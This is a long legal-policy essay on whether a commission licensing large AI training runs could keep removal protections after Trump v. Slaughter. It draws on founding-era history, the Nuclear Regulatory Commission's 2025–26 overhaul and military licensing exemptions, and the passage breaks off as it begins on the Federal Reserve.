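A compute statute without its removal clause would be worse for a rival developer than no licensing law. The president currently has no general power to forbid a company to train a large model. Under such a statute, he could pressure commissioners to refuse the company a licence, or replace those who would not. The company could sue, but the refusal would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

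A company friendly to the president and planning a reckless run would gain much less from the change. It needs no approval without a licensing law, and it would easily get approval from a captured commission. The statute could still stop dangerous runs that the president also opposed. But it would no longer stop the ones he favoured, and the commissioners were protected from removal so that they could block those runs.

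A president who can dismiss commissioners can also get around a commission's other protections. At the time of the ruling, the five-seat FTC had only two members, both Republicans. The statute's limit of three members from one party did not prevent this, because the president had dismissed the Democrats and left their seats empty. Sotomayor warned that a president could similarly cut short any fixed term, or keep dismissing members until only the chair remained.

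A compute statute might be a better candidate for Roberts's exception than most, because its sponsors could have said clearly on the record that they would prefer no veto to one the president controls. If a court applied the exception, it would probably strike down the licence requirement along with the commission rather than leave the veto under the president's control, and every training run could then go ahead.

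### Taking the veto back

Congress could try to repeal the veto over training runs once it saw who controlled it. But Gorsuch, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, explained that a president who wants to keep a power has a strong incentive to veto any bill that would take it away. Congress may therefore need a veto-proof majority to recover a power that it gave away with a simple majority. Sotomayor had the same worry about the powers of existing agencies.

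Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president could therefore preserve the commission's power to block training runs with the support of only 34 senators, even if everyone else in Congress wanted to abolish it. Congress could instead refuse to fund the commission, since it keeps control over spending, as Gorsuch noted. But if runs are forbidden until the commission approves them, a commission without money to process applications would block everyone.

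Gorsuch was also concerned about one person controlling many agencies at once. He described a business that is out of favour with the White House and survives an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from a second and an in-house case before a third. Even if an AI company met every safety standard for its training run, the president could similarly threaten it through the agencies that regulate its advertising, share sales or treatment of workers. A compute veto would add to this pressure, because a refusal could stop the company from building its main product.

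A licensing agency can also apply pressure without refusing a licence. Gorsuch cited a 2025 incident in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a late-night television host's remarks. The chairman suggested that the agency would have more work to do if broadcasters did not act, and added that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Developers who need a new licence for every large run would be vulnerable to similar threats, and they might have no formal decision to challenge in court.

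Gorsuch wanted the Court to respond by limiting the powers that Congress may give to agencies. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its power to make laws. The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims an extraordinary power to point to clear authority for it in a statute, which would make it harder for a president to claim a veto over training runs under an old law that never mentions AI.

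A statute that explicitly created the veto would satisfy the major questions doctrine, but it could still violate the nondelegation doctrine if it only told the commission to license runs "in the public interest". Gorsuch admitted that the Court has sometimes avoided enforcing that doctrine, so a vague standard might survive, but it would also give a captured commission wide discretion to deny a rival a license. If Congress specified the required safety tests in the statute, a developer that passed them would have a much better chance of overturning a refusal in court.

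## The unitary executive argument and the replies to it

The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* relied on the unitary executive theory. Its supporters believe that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *The President’s Removal Power* describes the underlying conflict as one between two overlapping powers: the president's power to control officials by dismissing them, and Congress's power to give officials some autonomy by law. Supporters of the theory resolve the conflict in the president's favour with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

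1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one president.
2. Officials who carry out statutes against private parties are using that power.
3. The president must answer to the voters for how they use it, and he cannot do so if he cannot dismiss them.
4. Because his power to dismiss them comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it.

If all of this is right, for-cause protection for the members of a licensing commission is invalid. Slaughter conceded that the president may dismiss purely executive officials at will, and that Article II gives him a general power of removal. But she regarded that power as a default that Congress could change by statute.

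In *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994), Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash argued mainly from the text that the Constitution creates only three kinds of power and three kinds of institution to use them, so an official who carries out the laws must belong to the president's branch. Aditya Bamzai and Prakash, in *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023), which Roberts cited, defended the historical claim that executive power at the founding included dismissing executive officials at pleasure. In a follow-up, *How to Think About the Removal Power* (2024), they explained that they had left open whether the president can also dismiss inferior officers whom someone else appointed. A keyholder appointed by the commissioners would be such an officer.

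### One president instead of a council

In 1787 most American states had a governor who could act only with the consent of a council. Several delegates at the Constitutional Convention wanted a council for the national government too, because a single executive reminded them of a king. The Convention chose a single president. James Wilson, who supported the choice, argued that putting more than one person in charge "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices".

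Alexander Hamilton made the same case to the public in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the Constitution. In No. 70 he argued that when several people share executive power, they blame one another and the public cannot tell whom to punish. In No. 72 he wrote that the people who manage the government's business are the president's "assistants or deputies" and ought to be "subject to his superintendence". The Supreme Court majority inferred that the president must be able to dismiss them, since he cannot superintend an assistant who can defy him.

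Justice Sotomayor objected that choosing one president over a council does not settle how freely he may dismiss his subordinates. She could also cite Hamilton, who wrote in Federalist No. 77 that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint" officials. He thought this an advantage because a new president could not dismiss the whole administration on his own.

Roberts answered that "displace" may have meant "replace", in which case Hamilton was saying only that the Senate must approve a successor. He also thought Sotomayor's reading clashed with the rest of *The Federalist*, since it would let the Senate force a new president to keep his predecessor's cabinet. By 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power.

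*Removal Rehashed* (Katz and Rosenblum, 2023), a critical reply to Bamzai and Prakash, unexpectedly gives Roberts's reading some support. It describes how John Adams got rid of a consul general in Portugal by nominating someone else, and notes that a president could "displace" an officer by appointing his successor. A post on the blog Reform Club (2023) suggested that Hamilton may have used the word in the same way. On the other side, Sotomayor could point to Joseph Story and James Kent, leading legal writers of the early nineteenth century, who both took Hamilton to mean dismissal.

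Even if Sotomayor is right about the word, No. 77 would offer little support for a compute commission's removal protections. On her reading, Hamilton expected the Senate to have a veto over dismissals. Congress rejected that veto in 1789, and Slaughter was not asking for one. The essay does suggest that Hamilton, a leading advocate of a single president, did not think the office came with an unlimited power of dismissal.

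Sotomayor's evidence from England seems stronger. Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even senior officials, and Bamzai and Prakash accept that a statute could override the usual rule of service at pleasure. For the theory to hold, then, a president's power to dismiss would have to be greater than a king's. Roberts does not discuss Parliament's restrictions in his opinion and relies instead on American sources such as Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1780 that appointing and removing executive officers was inherent in the executive.

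After an extensive review of eighteenth-century writing, Mortenson (2019) concluded in *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* that "executive power" meant only the power to execute laws. He called it "an empty vessel" until a legislature supplied laws or instructions to execute. This is a serious problem for the view that Article II gives the president further, unlisted powers. Wurman (2020) calls that view the residual theory and lists it as one of four plausible readings of the Vesting Clause.

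But two of Wurman's other readings start from the power to execute the laws, as Taft did in *Myers*. Someone who accepts Mortenson's definition can still argue that executing the laws requires control over the people who help execute them. Mortenson's findings do more to weaken the claim that Congress cannot limit that control. If executive power exists only to carry out what Congress enacts, it is more plausible that Congress may also set the terms of an official's service.

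### The Decision of 1789

The First Congress had to decide how the heads of the first departments could be removed. The draft bill for the Department of Foreign Affairs stated that its secretary was "to be removable by the President". Some members of the House thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, while others thought Congress could choose any arrangement. Madison led those who believed the Constitution had already given the power to the president, and a few members thought impeachment was the only way to remove anyone.

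Madison's side first defended the words in the draft, then turned against them because they might suggest that Congress was granting the removal power. The House replaced them with a clause about who would look after the department's papers "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President". The Senate also passed the bill, and Congress did the same for the War and Treasury departments. This became known as the Decision of 1789.

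Roberts took the new clause as recognition that the president's removal power comes from the Constitution. He compared it to the pardon and veto powers, which Congress cannot reduce by statute. Madison had said in the debate that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power, and Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote that the decision treated removal as fixed in the Constitution.

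Sotomayor replied that the House was arguing about the Senate's role, and that no version of the bill would have denied Congress the power to limit the reasons for a dismissal. She quoted Prakash's own 2006 article, *New Light on the Decision of 1789*, which had reached the same conclusion. Roberts thought the two issues were "one and the same", reasoning that Congress cannot restrict a power that the president holds without its permission. That does not quite follow, because the president could have the power unless a statute limits it. This was Slaughter's position, and the clause about the papers is consistent with it.

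Shugerman (2023), in *The Indecisions of 1789*, doubts that Congress decided even as much as Roberts supposed. The First Congress often wrote explanatory clauses into its statutes, so it could have declared what it thought the Constitution meant, but Madison moved away from an explicit statement. His opponents called this a retreat, and Shugerman thinks the ambiguity was deliberate. One likely reason was opposition in the Senate to the president's claim, which Senator William Maclay recorded in his diary. On this account, Madison's later letters presented a compromise as a victory, and modern judges have relied on the letters more than on the debates.

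The debates show that some members, including Madison, held the strong view, but they cannot establish that a majority in both chambers voted for it. Roberts needed that majority for the vote to settle the Constitution's meaning.

Madison also said in 1789 that there might be "strong reasons" why an officer like the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. A commissioner who rules on licence applications also does partly judicial work. Roberts answered that Madison actually proposed a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President", so the Comptroller would have depended on the Senate for another term, but the president could have removed him at any time.

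### The early commissions

Sotomayor also pointed to bodies that the First Congress created. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed part of the national debt, had five members: three cabinet secretaries, the vice president and the chief justice. The president could dismiss the secretaries, but he could not dismiss the vice president or the chief justice from their main offices. Sotomayor called the commission "at least semi-independent".

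Roberts replied that the president could still have excluded the vice president and the chief justice from the commission. Sotomayor answered that there is no evidence any president did so, and that a president could not have appointed a new vice president or chief justice to fill the seat. Roberts did not see that as a problem, because the president would be responsible for whoever remained.

The example is weaker than it looks because the president could dismiss three of the five members of a compute commission with this membership, and those three could approve or refuse any training run by simple majority. The two outside members could stop a reckless run only if the statute required at least four votes to approve one.

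The Revolutionary War Debt Commission had three members with terms that ended in July 1792, and its statute did not mention dismissal. Sotomayor cited recent scholarship for the view that people at the founding understood a fixed term to rule out earlier dismissal. Roberts read the statute's silence as allowing dismissal. He also argued that when Hamilton called the commissioners independent, he meant independent of the Treasury.

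If the founding evidence is unclear, later practice might settle the matter. Congress has protected commissioners from removal since 1887, with the agreement of more than a dozen presidents, and Sotomayor thought this 140-year practice deserved great weight. Roberts compared it to the legislative veto, which let one chamber of Congress cancel executive actions. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes over fifty years before the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. Sotomayor replied that the 1983 case depended on the Constitution's explicit rules for passing laws, and that there is no comparable text about removal.

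The history alone seems to favor the dissent's view that Congress may set some limits, though the sources do not prove it. Katz and Rosenblum complain that defenders of the theory have used the same historical examples for nearly fifty years. Some supporters of presidential control would presumably keep their view even if the history went against them, because they think such control makes government answerable to voters.

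### Who answers for a compute veto

Roberts wrote that when an official uses power badly, the people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". If a commission overestimates the danger of a training run and refuses it, and a foreign developer finishes a comparable model six months later, voters cannot dismiss the commissioners, and the president can truthfully say the decision was not his. Some of the commissioners may have dissented and others may have left, so it is hard even to tell who was at fault, which is what Hamilton disliked about councils. A mistake about a strategic technology could also do much more harm than a mistake about, say, misleading advertisements.

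Protecting the commissioners from the president might only make them depend on Congress instead. Elena Kagan, then a law professor, wrote in 2001 that insulating officials from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority" over their work. The Supreme Court majority quoted her, although she was by then a justice and dissented. A compute commission would need Congress to fund it and the Senate to confirm its members. If a developer planned a large data centre in the home state of the senator who chaired the funding committee, the commissioners might hesitate to refuse the developer a licence, and only that state's voters could vote the senator out.

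Still, a senator who pressures a commission does not command the army or the police. If the worry is that someone will use AI to seize power, a commission that depends on Congress is probably less dangerous than one that depends on the president.

Sotomayor thought the majority had also understated the control a president has over protected commissioners through the chair and the budget. The FTC's priorities changed noticeably under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. So voters who dislike a commission's policy can get at least some change by electing a different president. With a compute commission, the amount of change would depend on how many seats fall vacant during that president's term.

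The accountability argument has a bigger problem when the president is the danger, because voters can restrain him only if they find out what he has done. A developer refused permission for a training run will usually complain in public, but a company that trains a secret model for the president's security services has no reason to. Hamilton himself listed among the benefits of a single executive that misconduct is easier to discover, but a classified training run takes much of that benefit away.

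Elections may also come too late. A four-year term is long enough for sixteen consecutive 90-day training runs. A president in his second term cannot be elected again, so voters can punish only his party. If he used AI to avoid a fair election, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, voters could not punish anyone. Congress could impeach him, but conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present.

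Finkelstein and Painter (2023) consider dismissals as part of a "self-coup", in which a sitting leader seizes power that the law does not give him. They ask whether a dismissal that is itself a crime might be void. If courts accepted this, a commissioner fired for obstructing such a plot might have a claim even without a removal clause. But she would have to prove the crime, probably while the training run was already under way.

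Supporters of the unitary executive theory can share some of these fears. Gorsuch, for example, wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) notes that Prakash, long one of the theory's leading advocates, has more recently warned about the growth of executive power. One can consistently think that the Constitution gives the president control of every licensing body and conclude that Congress should not create one with a compute veto.

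The case for presidential control of the veto therefore depends on most abuses being visible and on a normal election following soon enough to matter. It also depends on the president caring about the election's result, for his own sake or his party's.

The case for protected commissioners depends on different assumptions. One is that the president is more likely to abuse the veto than the commissioners or the developers and legislators who would lobby them. The other is that he would obey a court order to reinstate a commissioner, because a removal clause does nothing against a president who ignores judges. The clause would help most against a president willing to bully a regulator but unwilling to defy a court. Such a president seems more common than a usurper, so the protection would be worth having if Congress could still grant it.

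### When the president calls a run a military need

A president might also argue that no civilian commission can refuse a training run that the armed forces need, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. This argument does not depend on the removal power. Even if Congress could protect the commissioners from removal, a court might find that they had no authority over such a run. A president who can dismiss them would still need the argument if the statute itself forbids the run or if the commission lacks a quorum to approve it.

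The closest precedent is probably *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to keep a strike from interrupting production, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. To win such a case, the president has to show that the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot override.

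Jackson's only example in *Youngstown* of a president losing when he acted against the will of Congress was *Humphrey's Executor*, as Sotomayor pointed out. That case is no longer good law, but the Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* still cited *Youngstown* as proof that the president "is not all powerful".

A company training a model in its own data centre under a military contract looks much like a steel mill, a private domestic business producing something the armed forces want. If Congress had required a licence for the run, the president probably could not exempt the company. He would have a stronger claim if the armed forces trained the model on their own computers, since he would then be directing military equipment. But Congress also has military powers, including funding the armed forces and making rules for them. It is hard to predict how a court would rule, especially during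 a war.

The dissenters in *Slaughter* also recognised a limit here. Sotomayor wrote that even under *Humphrey's Executor*, courts could step in if a statute kept the president from doing his own constitutional job "in areas like war or foreign affairs". A president would have to show that refusing a particular training run kept him from doing that job. The length of a large run would count against him, because a project that takes several months is less urgent than a battlefield decision. He could reply that an enemy was about to finish a comparable model.

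Mortenson's research would narrow the president's argument. He found that eighteenth-century writers used a separate term, the royal prerogative, for the Crown's non-statutory powers over national security and foreign affairs. If he is right, the president cannot base a military exemption on the words "executive power" and has to rely on his position as commander in chief.

Congress could avoid the dispute by exempting military runs, much as military reactors are exempt from civilian licensing. But if the president alone could decide which runs are military, he could exempt any company he liked. Congress could limit the exemption to runs on computers owned by the armed forces, and inspectors could verify the ownership. That would stop him from relabelling a friend's commercial project as military, though the military's own models would still go unreviewed.

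The military argument would be less useful to a president who wanted to block a rival. *Youngstown* was about a president taking control of private property without authority from Congress, and an order to shut down a rival's data centre would raise much the same problem. The president would do better to get the commission to refuse the rival a licence.

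## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Since 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided whether private companies may build and run reactors, so it is the closest American precedent for a commission that licenses training runs. Congress gave it most of the protections that a drafter might copy, including the 1887 removal clause. In June 2025, President Trump became the first president to dismiss a commissioner. Three weeks earlier, he had ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and told the Energy Department to authorise test reactors without the NRC.

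### The 1974 design

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved licensing to the NRC. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code sets out the NRC's structure. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The first members had terms of one to five years, so one term ends every 30 June. Someone who replaces a member mid-term serves only the rest of that term, which keeps the terms staggered. The president may remove a member on the three grounds of the 1887 formula.

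Unlike Senator Bennet's platform bill, the NRC's statute does not let members stay on after their terms expire. A president can therefore leave one more seat vacant each year by nominating no one.

The president chooses the chair and can demote him or her at will. Every member has one vote and full access to information, but the chair supervises most of the staff, distributes their work and controls spending. In 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, President Carter strengthened the chair's position so that one person would answer for the agency's management. He left policy, rules and individual cases to the full commission, according to his message reprinted in the U.S. Code. The other members must approve the chair's choices for the most senior staff jobs.

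The commission has five seats, but three members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two votes can be enough to grant a licence. A compute statute could require three votes in favour regardless of attendance, but if only three members attended, any one of them could block a training run.

To get a licence, a company submits its design and safety analysis, and the NRC charges it by the hour for the review. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation conducts most of the review, and the commission can dismiss the office's director at will. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examines difficult safety questions. Outsiders can raise specific objections, called contentions. If the NRC admits one, a presiding officer holds a hearing and issues a decision, which the losing side can appeal to the commissioners.

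The NRC sometimes refuses applications. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) mentions a company whose design the NRC rejected because the company had not supplied information about possible accidents. The law forbids a commercial reactor without a licence, so never deciding an application has the same practical effect as refusing it.

### What carries over to AI

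Bennet's bill shares the NRC's structure, except for the removal clause and the staggered terms. Altman's proposal and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would require a licence, as the NRC does.

The comparison between reactors and AI training runs is weakest after the licence has been granted. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and its owner needs the NRC's continued permission to run it. The commission can inspect it, order changes or refuse to renew the licence. A finished model can be copied to another data centre in hours, and if a commission licenses only training, the developer needs no further permission from it to run the model.

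The NRC also has more time to decide than a compute commission would. It took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible training run lasts less than nine months, so a compute commission would have to decide in weeks.

A commission overseeing AI training runs would have less evidence to base its decisions on than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. Engineers can calculate how a reactor would behave if a pump failed because they know the physics, whereas an AI developer asked for similar accident scenarios could only offer forecasts.

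NPR notes that presidents mostly left the NRC alone for fifty years, but that is weak evidence about how they would treat a compute commission. A president rarely gains much politically from which electricity company gets a reactor. A decision on a large training run could determine which company leads the AI industry, and therefore whether a friend of the president owns the leading company.

### Executive Order 14300

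On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He complained that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm done by so much caution. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that developers later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump was in effect accusing the commission of wrongful refusal, though these figures don't show how far its delays, rather than other factors, led companies to stop building reactors.

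The order sets an 18-month deadline for final decisions on new reactors and a one-year deadline for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The time limits pause only if the applicant is at fault. A missed deadline doesn't automatically grant a licence, but the NRC must limit the hourly fees it can recover. Fees can make a regulator less dependent on the president's budget, but here the president used them to pressure the NRC, so a compute statute that relied on fees would need to set the rules for collecting them.

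Trump also ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. Proposals were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by 23 November 2026. The NRC had to work on them with the White House budget office and its team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative. The order required the agency to cut staff but allowed some functions to grow, including the licensing of new reactors. It also required the agency to shrink the expert advisory committee to the legal minimum.

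Congress had asked for some of these changes. Trump's order quotes a 2024 law that requires the NRC to license efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy, and Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points to an earlier reform law from 2019. So faster licensing alone does not show that the president had taken control of the commission. But the quoted passage gives White House staff no role in writing the rules.

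At least one person who came to the NRC with DOGE, a lawyer named Seth Cohen, sat on the steering committee for the rewrite, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that defends the changes. Cohen later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy and has denied that the aim was to make the NRC as small as possible. The White House also reviews the finished drafts. The NRC lists Executive Order 14215, which extended that review to independent agencies, among the orders it addressed in a final rule of October 2026.

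The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, cited by Freedom Bunker. The NRC had dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. Most officials and outsiders whom the auditors interviewed were not worried about safety, though the auditors thought it too soon to judge the new ways of working. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

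### One dismissal

On 13 June 2025 a White House personnel official emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson that his position was "terminated effective immediately". The email gave no reason. When NPR asked for one, a spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" and that the president may remove employees within his own executive branch. She did not accuse Hanson of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him "without cause".

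Trump himself had appointed him in 2020, Biden made him chair in 2021, and the Senate approved another term in 2024 with a large bipartisan majority, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*. That term would have lasted until 2029. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* noted that no president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before.

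Hanson was one of three Democrats on the commission, so his dismissal ended their majority. Annie Caputo resigned in July, leaving three members, two of them Democrats, which was exactly a quorum. Trump could have stopped all of the commission's votes by dismissing one more member, but he wanted reactors approved, and they cannot go ahead without a licence, so he had a reason to keep the commission working. A president whose main aim was to block a rival's training run would have no such reason under a rule that forbids runs until a commission approves them.

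The Senate confirmed Ho Nieh for Hanson's seat and Douglas Weaver for Caputo's, and both took office in December 2025. Nuclear News' *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026) lists both as Republicans. In January 2026 Trump made Nieh chair in place of David Wright, who remained a commissioner. Weaver began a full term in June 2026, which gave the commission this membership:

| Commissioner | Party | Term ends on 30 June |
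|---|---|---|
| Bradley Crowell | Democrat | 2027 |
| Matthew Marzano | Democrat | 2028 |
| Ho Nieh (chair) | Republican | 2029 |
| David Wright | Republican | 2030 |
| Douglas Weaver | Republican | 2031 |

No term expires before June 2027, so these five are still the commissioners in December 2026 unless someone leaves early. If Trump had kept Hanson, the first Democratic seat to open would have been Crowell's, in the summer of 2027. By dismissing Hanson, he got a Republican majority about 18 months sooner without breaking the party limit. Staggered terms would have imposed that delay only if the removal clause had held.

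The NRC's removal protection is still in the statute, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it probably protects no one. *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, lists the NRC among the affected commissions. The effect on how commissioners vote is harder to measure. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, recalled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets, resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term. She strongly doubts it would do so again (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, 2026).

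### The new rules

The commission began finishing its rewrite in October 2026, a month before Trump's deadline:

| Subject | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Proposed in July 2026 | Drops the duty to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" |
| Reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed in September 2026 | Broad overhaul of the existing rules |
| Government test data | Final on 22 October 2026 | Applicants may reuse evidence from Energy Department and military reactors |
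| Contested hearings | Final, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 | Hearings end within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity |
| Expert advisory committee | Published on 17 November 2026, to take effect on 1 February 2027 | Fewer subjects for review |

Rowe (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible* that the NRC said its radiation proposal would still provide adequate protection. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described the wider overhaul as another step in carrying out Trump's order.

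The hearing rule most affects people who object to a licence. Hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review and often took years. Now a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the NRC admits an objection, perhaps within weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that the NRC's staff no longer has to produce a hearing file. Objectors may therefore have to argue before they have seen the agency's full analysis. The NRC dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations, and it has not changed the safety standards an applicant must meet.

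The advisory committee shows how much a president can change without Congress. The law caps it at 15 members but sets no minimum. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the new rule sets a minimum of seven and ends the committee's reviews of licence renewals. The committee also loses its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. Serious objections by 17 December could still stop the change from taking effect in February. If Congress wanted an outside panel to examine every large training run, the compute statute would have to require those reviews and set the panel's size, because a commission that follows the president's wishes can cut whatever the law leaves to its discretion.

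None of this proves that the NRC now approves unsafe reactors. In September 2026 it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months. Freedom Bunker gives an earlier estimate of 36 months for the same kind of licence. The faster decision could mean less waste or less scrutiny. The White House also reportedly pressed the NRC on rules, staff and deadlines, not on a particular application. But so few companies train the largest AI models that a general rule could be written with one company in mind.

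### Reactors that need no licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not give civilian regulators control of every reactor. Section 110 exempts facilities that a company builds or operates "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". That commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Energy Department has since taken over this contracting role. Section 110 also exempts reactors that the Defense Department makes or acquires under the act's chapter on military uses, even when a contractor runs them.

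In 1974 Congress narrowed the first exemption. Section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act requires an NRC licence for some of the Energy Department's demonstration reactors. Congress did not change the military exemption, which the NRC's regulations repeat in *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* (eCFR).

| Reactor | NRC licence |
|---|---|
| A company's commercial reactor | Needed |
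| An Energy Department demonstration reactor that supplies an electric utility's system | Needed, unless it predates the 1974 act |
| An Energy Department demonstration reactor that is meant to show a design is suitable for commercial use | Needed, unless it predates the 1974 act |
| Any other reactor built and run for the Energy Department's account, such as one for research | Not needed |
| A reactor that the Defense Department acquires for military use | Not needed |

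The Energy Department's authority over a reactor depends on what the reactor is for. That test is hard to apply to a start-up's first reactor, which may be both an experiment and an advertisement for the product the company hopes to sell. If the department calls it research, the NRC would have to challenge another part of the president's administration to get jurisdiction.

Trump made heavy use of this exemption. On the day he ordered the NRC's reform, he signed *Executive Order 14301* (2025), which puts test reactors under the Energy Department if they could be running within two years of a complete application. The order also created a pilot programme for test reactors outside the national laboratories, with a target of at least three in operation by 4 July 2026, according to Akin's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025).

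*The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the department beat the target, with four advanced reactors reaching criticality by the deadline. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen while it produces very little power. Still, the four reached criticality within 14 months of the order, less time than the NRC now has just to decide on a new commercial reactor.

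The Army is using the military exemption. In August 2026 its Janus Program awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate very small reactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Section 110's exemption also covers contractors, so the companies would not need the NRC's permission if the reactors count as the Defense Department's own.

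A company that has proved its design in this way still needs a licence to sell it commercially. To make that easier, Trump ordered the NRC to review only the new risks of commercial use, not those the two departments had already dealt with. The final rule of October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants may reuse the government's data, but they must explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor, and the NRC says it will still do an independent review. Critics quoted by FedScoop, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that some of the data would be classified and that the military accepts different risks in its reactors. The NRC responded by adding a clause to the rule confirming that its safety standards had not changed.

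### The same gap for training runs

A compute commission limited to private runs would leave the president a similar way around it. Suppose Congress required a licence for any company's run above 10²⁷ FLOP but copied the exemptions in section 110. An Energy Department laboratory could train a larger model on its own supercomputer without asking the commission. So could a company working under contract for the Army, even in its own data centre. The president wouldn't need to dismiss anyone or argue that the Constitution lets him override the commission, because these runs wouldn't need a licence.

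The president could also use the gap selectively. A friendly company would get a government contract and start at once, while its rival waited for a licence. This could happen even if both companies followed the law and the commissioners were honest.

This gap would be more serious for AI than for reactors. A test reactor on a military base cannot supply a city, so the company has to build another reactor, which the NRC can examine. A model needs to be trained only once. If the contract let the company keep a copy of the weights, it could sell access to the model without ever starting a run that required a licence.

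Some checks would remain. Congress has to fund government contracts, and the department in charge could impose its own safety tests, as the Energy Department does for its reactors. But the department answers to the president, and a classified programme is hard for most members of Congress to follow.

To close the gap, a statute would have to cover the government explicitly. Its main clause could read: "No person, including any department, agency or armed force of the United States and any contractor acting for one, may begin a training run above the threshold without a licence." If it said only "company" or "person", a court would have to decide whether the Army counts. The statute would need several other provisions:

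- **Purpose and ownership.** The requirement should apply whoever owns the computers, whoever pays and whatever the run is for. Otherwise a department could avoid it by calling a commercial project research.
- **Other laws.** Section 202 gives way to the military exemption and to any "other law". A compute statute should do the reverse and recognise an exemption only if a later law mentions the licence requirement by name.
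- **Military runs.** If Congress exempts runs on the armed forces' own computers, the commission should hear of each one before it starts. Nobody outside the armed forces should be able to use the resulting model, including a contractor or a domestic police agency, until the commission has reviewed it as if it were a new run.
- **Evidence.** The commission should have staff with security clearances and a duty to do its own review, so that a department cannot settle the question by certifying that its model is safe.

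Enforcement would be harder against the Army than against a private company. The Justice Department is unlikely to sue the Army on the commission's behalf, and the attorney general could issue a binding opinion that the Army's run needs no licence. A lock on the chips would avoid that problem if the statute also required one in government data centres. Congress could also bar every department from spending money on an unlicensed run.

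Even under a statute with all these clauses, the president could dismiss commissioners who refused a department's application. But the run would still need approval from a working commission. If the statute copied the NRC's voting rule, approval would require three members present and two of their votes.

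## The Federal Reserve and Trump v. Cook

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC but refused to let him dismiss Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the American central bank, which sets interest rates and supervises banks. The Congressional Research Service describes *Trump v. Cook* as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officers at will. A commission with a veto over large AI training runs could keep its removal clause if it qualified for this exception.

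### What protects the Board

The Fed has 12 regional banks, which commercial banks own, and a Board of Governors in Washington that supervises them. The president appoints the seven governors to staggered 14-year terms with the Senate's consent and may remove them only "for cause". Unlike the NRC's statute, the Federal Reserve Act does not list the causes.

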